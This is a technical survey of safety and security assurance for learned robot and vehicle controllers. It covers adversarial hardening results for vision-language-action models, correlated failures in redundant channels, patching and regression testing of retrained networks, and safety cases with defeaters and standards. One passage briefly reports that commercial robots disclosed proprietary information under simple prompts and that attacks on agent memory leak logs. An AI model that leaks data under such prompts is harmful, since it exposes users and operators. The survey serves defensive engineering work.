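Adversarial training hardens a network against attack by adding disturbed examples to its training data, but it can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this loss by comparing 186 hardened image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four tests. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the 30 hardened networks averaged 73.1% accuracy on undisturbed images, 8.5 points below their ordinary counterparts. Under a standard attack, they averaged 46.7%.

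Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Even if the ordinary networks got every attacked image wrong, hardening would improve overall accuracy only when attackers disturbed more than about 15% of the images. Almost no robot will face attacks that often. But average accuracy is the wrong measure if the attacker can choose the one image in a million on which an error injures somebody.

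The trade-off appears to be much smaller for robot policies. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation, with 500 attempts for each figure in the table. The last column shows the results after the attacker adjusted the disturbance to the hardened model.

| Tasks | Training | No attack | Original attack | Readjusted attack |
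|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied goals | Ordinary | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Varied goals | Hardened | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long tasks | Ordinary | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long tasks | Hardened | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

Hardening lowered success by less than one percentage point when there was no attack, but on long tasks it lost about half of its protection once the attacker adapted. Protection against one attack may also be useless against another. With a different vision-language-action (VLA) model, the same training gave 60.4% success under the attack it was meant for and 2.8% under a second one. Another training method gave 74.6% and 73.0% under the same two attacks, but the paper that introduced it also introduced the second attack, so the method was probably well suited to that attack.

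Average success can also hide the loss of a particular ability. Watanabe and colleagues hardened SmolVLA against hostile lighting by randomly changing the colours, brightness and sharpness of its training images. In two of their three simulated test sets, the hardened model did about as well as before under normal light. But it had learned to ignore colour, and did equally well on grey images. On a real arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, success in normal light fell from 78.8% to 48.8%, and nine in ten failures involved the wrong ball. A household robot trained this way might bring the wrong bottle of pills.

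The team avoided this loss by varying everything except hue, which raised success on that task to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under attack. The improvement was much smaller with a second VLA, which already often confused the colours. Developers can also add a detector without changing the controller. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests one that raised success under one attack from 0–7% to 42–73%. Without an attack, success changed by at most three percentage points, but 100 attempts per set of tasks are too few to rule out a real loss of a few points.

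### Logs and private homes

Investigators want a full record of what a robot sensed and did. *EmbodiedGovBench*, by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), lists seven things to measure, one of which is whether the audit trail is complete, including who requested an action, which checks it passed and whether a person intervened. In a home, however, a full record of what the robot sensed also shows the residents undressing, arguing and taking medicine. Unlike a fixed security camera, a robot also follows them from room to room. Perlo and colleagues note that commercial robots have disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts. *Safety in Embodied AI*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lists leaked logs among the consequences of attacks on an agent's memory.

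*ARC* (2026) gives the example of a robot that delivers meals in a care home. The robot relies mainly on heat and depth sensors, and may record colour video only to diagnose a fault, for a limited time and with explicit authorisation. This protects the residents' privacy well. But if the robot knocks a resident over before anyone has authorised video, investigators have only the heat and depth readings, which may not show that the resident was holding out a hand to stop it.

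The robot could instead keep video in encrypted storage and overwrite it every few minutes unless a collision or an alarm triggers a save. That would preserve the video of the fall, but it would lose evidence of failures that trigger no save, which are the hardest to discover in other ways. Waymo's cars drove past school buses for weeks before the company knew, so video overwritten every five minutes would not have helped.

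### Two channels that fail together

Engineers often use two independent channels for a critical function, so that one can detect what the other misses. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the errors are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million. For errors with correlation ρ, the probability is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each channel.

| Correlation between errors | Both channels miss |
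|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two channels' failures makes a joint failure about 100 times more likely than if the channels failed independently, so the second channel reduces misses by a factor of ten instead of a thousand.

Learned channels are unlikely to be independent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), by Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, reports that correlated errors were pervasive, and most substantial among models that shared similar algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. For example, if two camera networks are trained on the same recordings, and those recordings include few wheelchairs at night, both networks may fail to detect one. The correlation may well grow as more developers start from the same few large models,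 which are popular because they are accurate.

Using different types of sensors helps because low sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines them, and that a calibration error can shift positions while each sensor still looks healthy. An attacker can also exploit weaknesses that networks share, because a disturbance developed against one network often works on another. More diversity would reduce these shared weaknesses, but it would also give the security team two sets of software to patch.

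Developers can measure how often both channels fail together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates. By the rule of three, showing that both channels miss the same pedestrian in fewer than one in a million cases takes three million pedestrians without a joint miss. For many pairs of learned channels, it may be more honest to claim a rate below one in 10,000, which takes only 30,000 pedestrians to show.

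### When a patch can't wait

Suppose somebody publishes a way to make a warehouse robot arm drop its load. The security team wants to patch every arm within days, before others copy the attack, but the safety team's evidence describes the old version. If the weakness is in the neural network itself, fixing it means retraining, which can change what the arm does in situations unrelated to the attack.

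The conflict is more serious when a machine takes longer to produce new evidence. If one warehouse arm needs three weeks to show again that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 items, seven arms could do so in three days. Running many vehicles at once does not solve the problem for a robotaxi company, because even its whole fleet would need more than a year to drive enough miles to assess the rate of deaths.

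Many patches don't change the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that an update may need only a local check if the component still meets its contract with the others. An update that changes the contract may invalidate several claims that depend on it. Engineers still lack principled rules for deciding which evidence remains valid. For example, encrypting the link to a camera changes none of the network's parameters, but it adds delay, which a check against the contract would miss if the contract didn't cover timing.

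Changes outside the software can also make old evidence obsolete. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists recalibrated sensors, new tools and payloads, changes to cloud services and new kinds of user. It recommends targeted tests after minor changes and a new evaluation after changes to the robot's body, authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour. This is sensible, but nobody knows whether retraining a network has changed the core behaviour until they have tested it.

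### Regression testing a retrained part

For ordinary software, tools trace which parts of a program depend on the changed lines and rerun only the regression tests that involve those parts, but this method doesn't work for a retrained network because no lines have changed.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, studied a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole using separate networks for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. Replacing only the reaching network with another trained version raised the success rate of the whole task by as much as 55 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 59, depending on the version.

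Rerunning every test did not settle which updates were safe. Over 48 updates, full retesting agreed with the reference verdict 75% of the time. Testing the new network by itself agreed equally often and took much less effort. Some of the disagreement arose because the reference counted any update without a measurable improvement as a regression, whereas the retest tolerated a drop of five percentage points. Noise also makes small regressions hard to detect. If each version succeeds in about half of 100 independent runs, the difference between them has a standard error of about seven points, so a real five-point drop is hard to see. Testing the new network by itself first, then using full retesting only for close calls, agreed with the reference 81% of the time and took half the effort.

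Average success is also a poor criterion for release. If the old version passes 950 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 960, the new version may have fixed 25 failures and introduced 15, and all 15 new failures could involve people in wheelchairs. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check that reports the change in accuracy and also flags each test whose result got worse. It treats each flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. A robot's fallback can hide these failures by completing the task after the new network fails. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) avoids this by testing the new network on each skill separately, including every skill that earlier updates added.

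A release test that counts only safety violations can give a nearly perfect score to a robot that never completes its task. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shield removed 98% to 100% of violations on five of six simulated tasks. The robot succeeded at none of the six because the shield kept discarding its actions.

### Releasing in stages and going back

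In a staged release, the developer installs an update on a few machines, watches them and then installs it on the rest. This limits the harm from a bad update. Suppose a company with 4,000 cars first installs a security patch on 40 of them, each driving 200 miles a day. If the patch introduces a fault that appears on average once in 100,000 miles, the 40 cars have a 95% chance of encountering it within about 37 days. During that time, the other 3,960 cars would still have the security weakness. They may be in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the two versions to find out what the patch fixed.

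A faster schedule closes the weakness sooner but catches only common faults. After three days, the 40 cars have driven 24,000 miles and have about a 21% chance of having encountered the fault. Staged release also provides little evidence about whether the repair works, because an attacker may not target the cars during the trial.

In the skill-module study, Qin and colleagues planted 12 bad updates. A test before release stopped all 12, but it also rejected 22.5% of the good updates. Because only 12 bad updates were tried, the test could still miss as many as 22% of them in general, at 95% confidence. A separate detector, which triggers a rollback to the previous version if an update performs badly after release, caught nine of the 12. All three misses came from the same training run, so the detector may fail systematically with some networks.

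Reverting to an older network doesn't fully restore the earlier state. The network's parameters are unchanged, but the kitchen or warehouse may have changed since it was trained. Advice that the robot has stored from experience may also be outdated. If the newer version kept failing to grasp cups, the robot may have recorded that it should avoid using its learned controller for them, and it would still follow this advice after the old, competent version returned. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* marks such advice as unverified after each change, so that the robot can try again.

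Security engineers often prevent machines from installing older software, since an attacker could otherwise bring back a known weakness. Safety engineers, however, want to be able to return quickly to an earlier version. Keeping separate version numbers for the neural network's parameters and the surrounding software lets a developer revert one without the other, but this doesn't help when the weakness is in the parameters.

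The timing of an update also matters. *EmbodiedGovBench* changed a simulated household robot's software in the middle of 25 tasks. A planner with built-in checks detected every change and never violated the new permissions, but it scored 0.32 out of 1 for continuing safely after an upgrade because it had trouble revalidating its plan. Planners without those checks scored zero. Installing updates only while the machine is parked or idle avoids this problem but leaves the old software running for a few more hours.

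If a patch can't wait for new evidence, it is often best to restrict the machine first. A delivery robot could drive more slowly, stay away from stairs or disconnect from the network until tests on the new version are complete. The customer loses some service, but neither the safety team nor the security team has to compromise. This doesn't work for a machine whose users depend on it, such as a robot that lifts a disabled person out of bed.

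### Changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators have a partial solution to the update problem, the predetermined change control plan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its approach in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits the plan with the original device. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol with criteria each change must meet, and an assessment of benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

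One example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on a locked dataset, with no patient in both the training and test data. They also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients to check that no group was worse off. Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%).

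The idea would suit some robot updates. For example, a plan could let a manufacturer retrain a kitchen robot on new kinds of crockery if its force limits stay the same and it passes a fixed set of tests. But urgent security patches often respond to a weakness that nobody foresaw, so no plan will have described them. Testing is also harder in a closed loop. A developer can test both versions of Fibresolve on the same patients' data, but a new driving network's actions change the scenes it meets next, so recordings made with the old network are not enough to test it. If a developer tests dozens of updates on the same locked test set, some will pass by luck.

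*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) finds that robot safety standards assume behaviour that is fixed before use, with no clear way to recertify a robot that changes and no agreed way to audit the change afterwards. Auditing is easier if the change is confined to a separate piece of code or a small add-on network and the main network stays the same. *ARC* would tie a robot's permission to operate to its current performance, so that the permission lapses when measured performance no longer justifies it. This works for frequent failures such as dropped plates, but performance data will not show the risk of an injury that occurs once in ten million hours before the injury happens.

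*Governable Individuals* (2026) cites UN Regulation No. 156 and the standard ISO 24089, which require carmakers to manage software updates in an orderly way, for instance by recording which version each vehicle runs. This makes it possible to trace a bad update, but it doesn't establish that a retrained network is safe. The United States has not adopted the UN regulation, and its carmakers certify their own vehicles.

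### Analysing hazards and threats together

Many of these conflicts are easier to resolve before a machine is built. Carmakers already perform two separate analyses. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), they rate each threat by its impact and how much time, skill and equipment an attack would take.

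The pattern of shadows shows why the two analyses need to be connected. In the HARA, a situation that arises once in ten million trips gets the lowest rating for exposure and may not lead to a strict requirement. In the TARA, the same pattern might be rated as easy to reproduce. Feng and colleagues point out that separate analyses can overlook harm that arises when software, sensors and motors interact, such as an attack that passes through several of them. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes a combined workflow for learned perception in cars, in which both analyses start from the same description of the system and its context, and engineers then compare the resulting safety and security goals.

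Another method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the machine. For every command, they ask when giving it, omitting it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon would be dangerous. Then they look for possible causes. An extension called STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes, so the causes of "the car fails to brake" would include a camera blinded by a person as well as one blinded by the sun.

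Some methods also search for contradictions. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method that automatically compares safety and security constraints in pairs. It could find that "stay still while a person is beside the car" conflicts with "take passengers away from an attacker", and the company could then decide which has priority before a passenger is in that situation.

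There is little evidence that these methods work for learned components. *UniSTPA* (2025) cites a study that found STPA effective for deriving safety constraints for fully automated vehicles, but notes that most work covers particular modules of conventional systems rather than end-to-end learned driving. For a conventional system, the diagram shows perception, prediction and planning, and the signals between them, which engineers can examine. If one network turns images into steering, the diagram shows a single box. The analysis can record "the network fails to detect a pedestrian" as a cause, but not which images would make that happen or how hard it would be for an attacker to produce one. A rating of an attack's feasibility can also become wrong as soon as somebody publishes a tool for carrying it out.

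Deriving more constraints on paper also doesn't show that a joint analysis prevents accidents. Showing that would require comparing similar machines that had gone through joint and separate analyses, and no such comparison seems to exist for robots with learned controllers. A search for contradictions also can't find a conflict that nobody wrote down. "Work under any lighting" and "tell red from blue" are compatible requirements, as SmolVLA's better training method showed. The conflict came from the first set of altered training images, and only a test with a real arm and two coloured balls revealed it.

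## Putting the evidence into a safety case

A test result, a proof or a monitor's record supports only a limited statement about a machine. A safety case combines these statements into one argument about the safety of the whole machine. Engineers start from a top claim, split it into sub-claims, and support the lowest ones with evidence. At each step they have to explain why the sub-claims are enough to support the claim above them, and the explanation usually depends on assumptions about the machine or its surroundings.

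A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. The engineers have to answer the defeater with evidence, change the drone, or accept the doubt and record it.

### One branch for a warehouse robot

For example, a safety case might cover a robot that carries boxes along aisles where people work. A learned controller drives it at up to 1.5 m/s. A second network watches the camera images and triggers the brakes if anyone comes within 3 metres. The claim is that the robot does not strike a person. No test can show that it never will, so the engineers aim for less than one strike in 100,000 hours.

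| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|
| The controller gives way to people crossing its path | Test: 3,000 staged crossings without a failure | Workers cross the way the testers did |
| The robot can stop before it reaches anyone detected 3 metres away | Proof from the equations of motion | The brakes achieve 1.5 m/s² with every load and on every floor |
| The monitor detects everyone who comes within 3 metres | Recordings of 3,000 people, none missed | The recordings resemble this warehouse on the night shift |
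| The fallback, an emergency stop, doesn't throw boxes at anyone | 500 emergency stops without a fallen box | Workers stack the boxes as neatly as the testers did |

The proof allows 0.2 seconds before the brakes act. The robot covers 0.3 metres in that time and another 0.75 metres while braking, and comes to rest after 1.2 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.92 metres in the same time, so the two need 2.97 metres between them. If a heavy load or a wet floor reduces the braking to 1 m/s², they need about 4.1 metres, and if they start only 2.97 metres apart, the robot is still moving when they meet.

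The step from the four sub-claims to the top claim also needs support, because it holds only if the robot has no other way of striking someone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call such a condition a sideclaim in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, and they think sideclaims are often the main source of remaining doubt.

The doubt is justified here because the robot can hit someone even when all the evidence in the table is correct. Suppose a worker kneeling behind a pallet stands up half a metre in front of the robot. The brakes work perfectly, but the robot hits the worker at about 1.3 m/s. The testers never staged this situation, the proof covers only people detected at 3 metres, and the recordings show people walking up in the open.

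### Why the pieces don't add up

The two results can be multiplied only if the controller and the monitor fail independently. By the rule of three, the controller fails in fewer than one crossing in 1,000, and the monitor misses fewer than one person in 1,000. If people cross the robot's path ten times an hour, independent failures would coincide less than once in 100,000 hours, which is the target.

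Nobody has counted the crossings. The two networks could also fail together, for example when someone in a grey coat walks down a dim aisle. A correlation of 0.1 between their errors would allow a strike about every 1,000 hours. Because each limit holds with 95% confidence, engineers can guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold.

The measures don't match either. The unit is a crossing in the tests, a person in the recordings and a stop in the brake trials, while the proof gives no rate. The testers described each scenario by the aisle and the direction of walking, whereas the people who made the recordings noted light, clothing and posture, so nobody can check whether all the evidence covers a person kneeling in a dim aisle when the robot is fully loaded. The proof covers a person walking in any direction but not one who runs, and the testers may have used only trained staff who knew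 the robot was coming.

*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes a real project that had similar trouble. DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, tried to write a single case for the safe navigation of an autonomous ferry. This proved impractical because the argument needed too many parts with too many dependencies, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show each other the details. The team instead gave each module a contract of assumptions and guarantees, as in the braking proof divided between modules.

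Reviewers can then ask whether a module could break its guarantee even if its assumptions hold, and whether one module's guarantee could be true while the assumption another module bases on it is false. The second question would expose the gap in the warehouse argument. The evidence supports the claim that the monitor detects everyone in view within 3 metres, but the argument relies on the monitor detecting everyone within 3 metres, including the worker hidden behind the pallet.

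*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) favors guarding learned components with conventional ones wherever possible. Replacing the camera network with a safety-rated laser scanner would make the third line of the table much easier to defend. But the robot would then stop for every stray pallet, and the scanner still couldn't detect a person behind one.

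### How much confidence the argument deserves

Engineers can certify aircraft without a billion hours of testing because they have other reasons to trust the design. With no other information, Bloomfield and Rushby explain, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n. If the engineers were already 95% confident that the system contained no faults, they can expect about 10n more. By Bayes' rule, the chance of those 10n hours passing without a failure is

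(θ + (1 − θ)x¹¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)x),

where θ is the confidence before testing that there are no faults, and x is the chance that a faulty system would survive the first n hours. For θ = 0.95 the result is never below 96%, and nearly all of that comes from θ. Nobody can honestly put θ at 95% for a learned controller, since some rate of error is normal for it.

Researchers have long tried to calculate confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. The simplest way is to multiply the confidence in each sub-claim. At 95% each, four sub-claims give 81% but twenty give 36%, so a thorough case looks worse than a short one. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this method but no longer do so for general use.

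Averaging has the opposite fault. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016), reviewed 12 methods and found implausible results for nine. With some methods, 19 strong sub-claims hide one that has almost no support. In another example, sub-claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. The warehouse engineers could raise their average the same way by reporting their crossings aisle by aisle.

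Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims relate. Confidence can rise when several checks address the same concern. They then multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim, so 90% confidence in the sub-claims together and 85% in the sideclaim gives 76.5% in the top claim. They answer the NASA examples by calculating confidence only for arguments already judged sound by reviewers, who should have rejected any that relied on a claim with almost no support. That is a fair answer, but it relies mostly on the reviewers' judgement. Graydon and Holloway also wanted controlled experiments or historical studies to show that such numbers can be trusted, and worked examples can't show that.

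Practitioners seem unconvinced. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites interviews with 19 of them, of whom one spoke well of quantitative methods. Even a rough number can be useful, though, if it shows how much depends on the argument being right:

risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong).

Suppose the robot strikes someone once in 100,000 hours if the argument is right and once in 1,000 if the errors are correlated. At P = 95%, the overall risk is about one strike in 17,000 hours, six times the claimed rate. More than four-fifths of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so another thousand staged crossings would help less than a study of whether the two networks fail together.

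P is also the number authors are most likely to overstate, because a company usually writes a safety case to get a machine approved. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of confirmation bias. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. A public inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

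Searching for defeaters is supposed to counter this bias. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search can become superficial and suffer from the same bias. Gohar and colleagues, who reviewed 46 papers, add that poor records make it possible to game an audit. Their proposed card records who raised each defeater, why the team accepted or dismissed it, and what risk remains. That would let an auditor see the rejected objections, which may be more informative than the finished argument.

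### Watching the claims in service

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. Repeated violations by one car may mean that its sensors are dirty, whereas too many violations across the fleet suggest a fault in the design or the safety case.

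Lagging indicators, such as the number of people struck, record harm that has already happened. Leading indicators give earlier warning, and several of the unchecked assumptions in the warehouse table could be monitored this way. For example, the robot can log its deceleration at every stop and flag any value below 1.5 m/s².

Distance to people is harder to use. If the robot measures it with the same network that detects them, a missed person produces no violation, and a worse detector may record fewer violations. Ceiling cameras or staff reports would be a better source. Some indicators avoid this problem because they don't need a correct answer to compare against. The sensors on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Counting such switches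 on earlier drives might have revealed the weakness.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use indicators to update confidence automatically. Their example is a network that found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106. From r successes and s failures they calculate

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2),

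which gives 0.956, 0.043 and 0.0008. During operation, a monitor checks what share of nearby cones the network misses in each frame. Periods without violations raise confidence gradually, and a violation lowers it at once.

The prompt penalty is sensible, but the rising confidence is less convincing. The method counts each frame as an observation and assumes that successive periods are independent, although another hundred frames from a car queuing beside the same cones add little evidence. The monitor also gets the cones' true positions from a simulator, and a car on the road has no such source.

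### What the standards ask and where they stop

| Document | What it asks for | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Rating hazards from malfunctions and developing parts with matching rigour | Has no dedicated methods for learned components |
| ISO 21448 (cars) | Finding conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour in a system without faults | Can't show how many unknown conditions remain |
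| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | A full safety case with SPIs, and long lists of hazards to consider | Sets no pass mark |
| ISO/PAS 8800, 2024 (cars) | Safety requirements, data management and an assurance argument for AI components | Sets no universal error rate |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024 (any sector) | Nothing binding; it describes ways to use AI in safety functions | Gives advice only |
| ISO 10218, 2025 edition (industrial robots) | Safety functions, limits on contact with people, and cybersecurity | Has no specific method for assuring a learned controller |

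Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by how well people could control it, which is a problem when the vehicle has no driver. They also note that ISO 21448 assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before release.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class and, with additional methods, the second, but no known methods are enough for the third. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this advice into requirements.

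The warehouse robot falls mainly under another standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. Machinery standards like this one measure reliability largely in dangerous faults per hour. This works well for a scanner whose electronics may fail, but a neural network that misses a kneeling worker in a camera image has no fault in this sense.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, will require an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It isn't clear whether this covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. If it does, the warehouse monitor will need an outside assessment; otherwise, the manufacturer may be able to assess it alone.

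The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment. The maker must then manage risks and data quality, keep logs and provide for human oversight. These product rules were due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Under either date, they do not bind robot makers in late 2026. The rules mostly exclude cars, because the EU plans to add similar requirements to its vehicle approval law.

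### Who checks the case

The developer knows the machine best but also has the strongest reason to approve it. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 requires reviewers who are independent of the developers in management, resources and release authority, though both groups may work for the same company.

An outside assessor is under less pressure to meet the deadline, but the developer usually chooses the assessor, pays the fee and decides what to disclose. A certificate may also cover less than the public assumes. For example, the audit of Waymo's remote assistance gave no error rate. Assessors would learn more if they could choose some of the tests and see the defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case) that the company had dismissed.

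Regulators can refuse permission, which gives their questions more force. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to have their safety cases accepted by the regulator. US carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles against federal standards. To review the warehouse case properly, a regulator would need people who understand both brake tests and neural networks, and few agencies have many.

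*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes shared software for safety cases. Developers would build a case with one tool, government bodies or accredited assessors would check its evidence with another, and a registry would keep each approved version. The registry is probably the most valuable part, because outsiders could compare cases and see which claims a company had dropped without announcing it.

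### Published cases and language models

Little is known about how good real safety cases are, because companies rarely publish them in full. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested language models on four published cases with between 24 and 76 elements each. Two of the cases used the same label for different elements. In a case for a drug infusion pump, the claim that overinfusion "is mitigated" had no argument or evidence supporting it. These cases may not represent industrial practice well, since authors often shorten a case to fit into a paper.

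Four models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote 960 reviews of these cases. One model identified the missing evidence about overinfusion, but all four sometimes made errors such as citing nonexistent elements or missing some duplicate labels. Their ratings of the cases agreed about as well as chance. Today's models are much stronger, so these error rates are out of date.

Models may be more useful for finding flaws in a case. Gohar and Lutz had lists of known defeaters for two cases and asked GPT-3.5, already an old model, to suggest defeaters for both. It fully matched more than half of the known ones and missed fewer than 15%. One of its new suggestions was that birds might attack a drone, which does happen. The defeaters it missed tended to concern assumptions behind the claim, such as the assumption that a machine was monitoring the right signal. The unchecked assumptions in the warehouse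 table are of this kind.

Someone then has to decide which of these objections, or defeaters, matter. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed how two experts had rated 171 defeaters. The experts' agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the worst case, they gave the same rating to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, when chance would have produced 57%. That score overstates their disagreement, because both experts gave most of the defeaters top marks, which made chance agreement likely.

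The team trained a program on the defeaters whose ratings the experts agreed on. The program can rate defeaters consistently, but the ratings only cover whether a defeater is specific and gives a reason. A vague defeater about worn brakes could therefore score badly even if worn brakes were the most important hazard.

Using models to write safety cases is riskier than using them to suggest defeaters, because a bad defeater wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a bad claim can end up in an approved case. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) asked whether there was "any science behind the buzz" and, according to *LLMs as Judges*, concluded that a definite answer needed more research. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) raises the possibility that people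 sometimes produce good cases because they struggle. An engineer who has to explain why 3 metres is enough may notice that nobody tested the brakes with a full load. A model could write a fluent paragraph on the same point without anyone checking.
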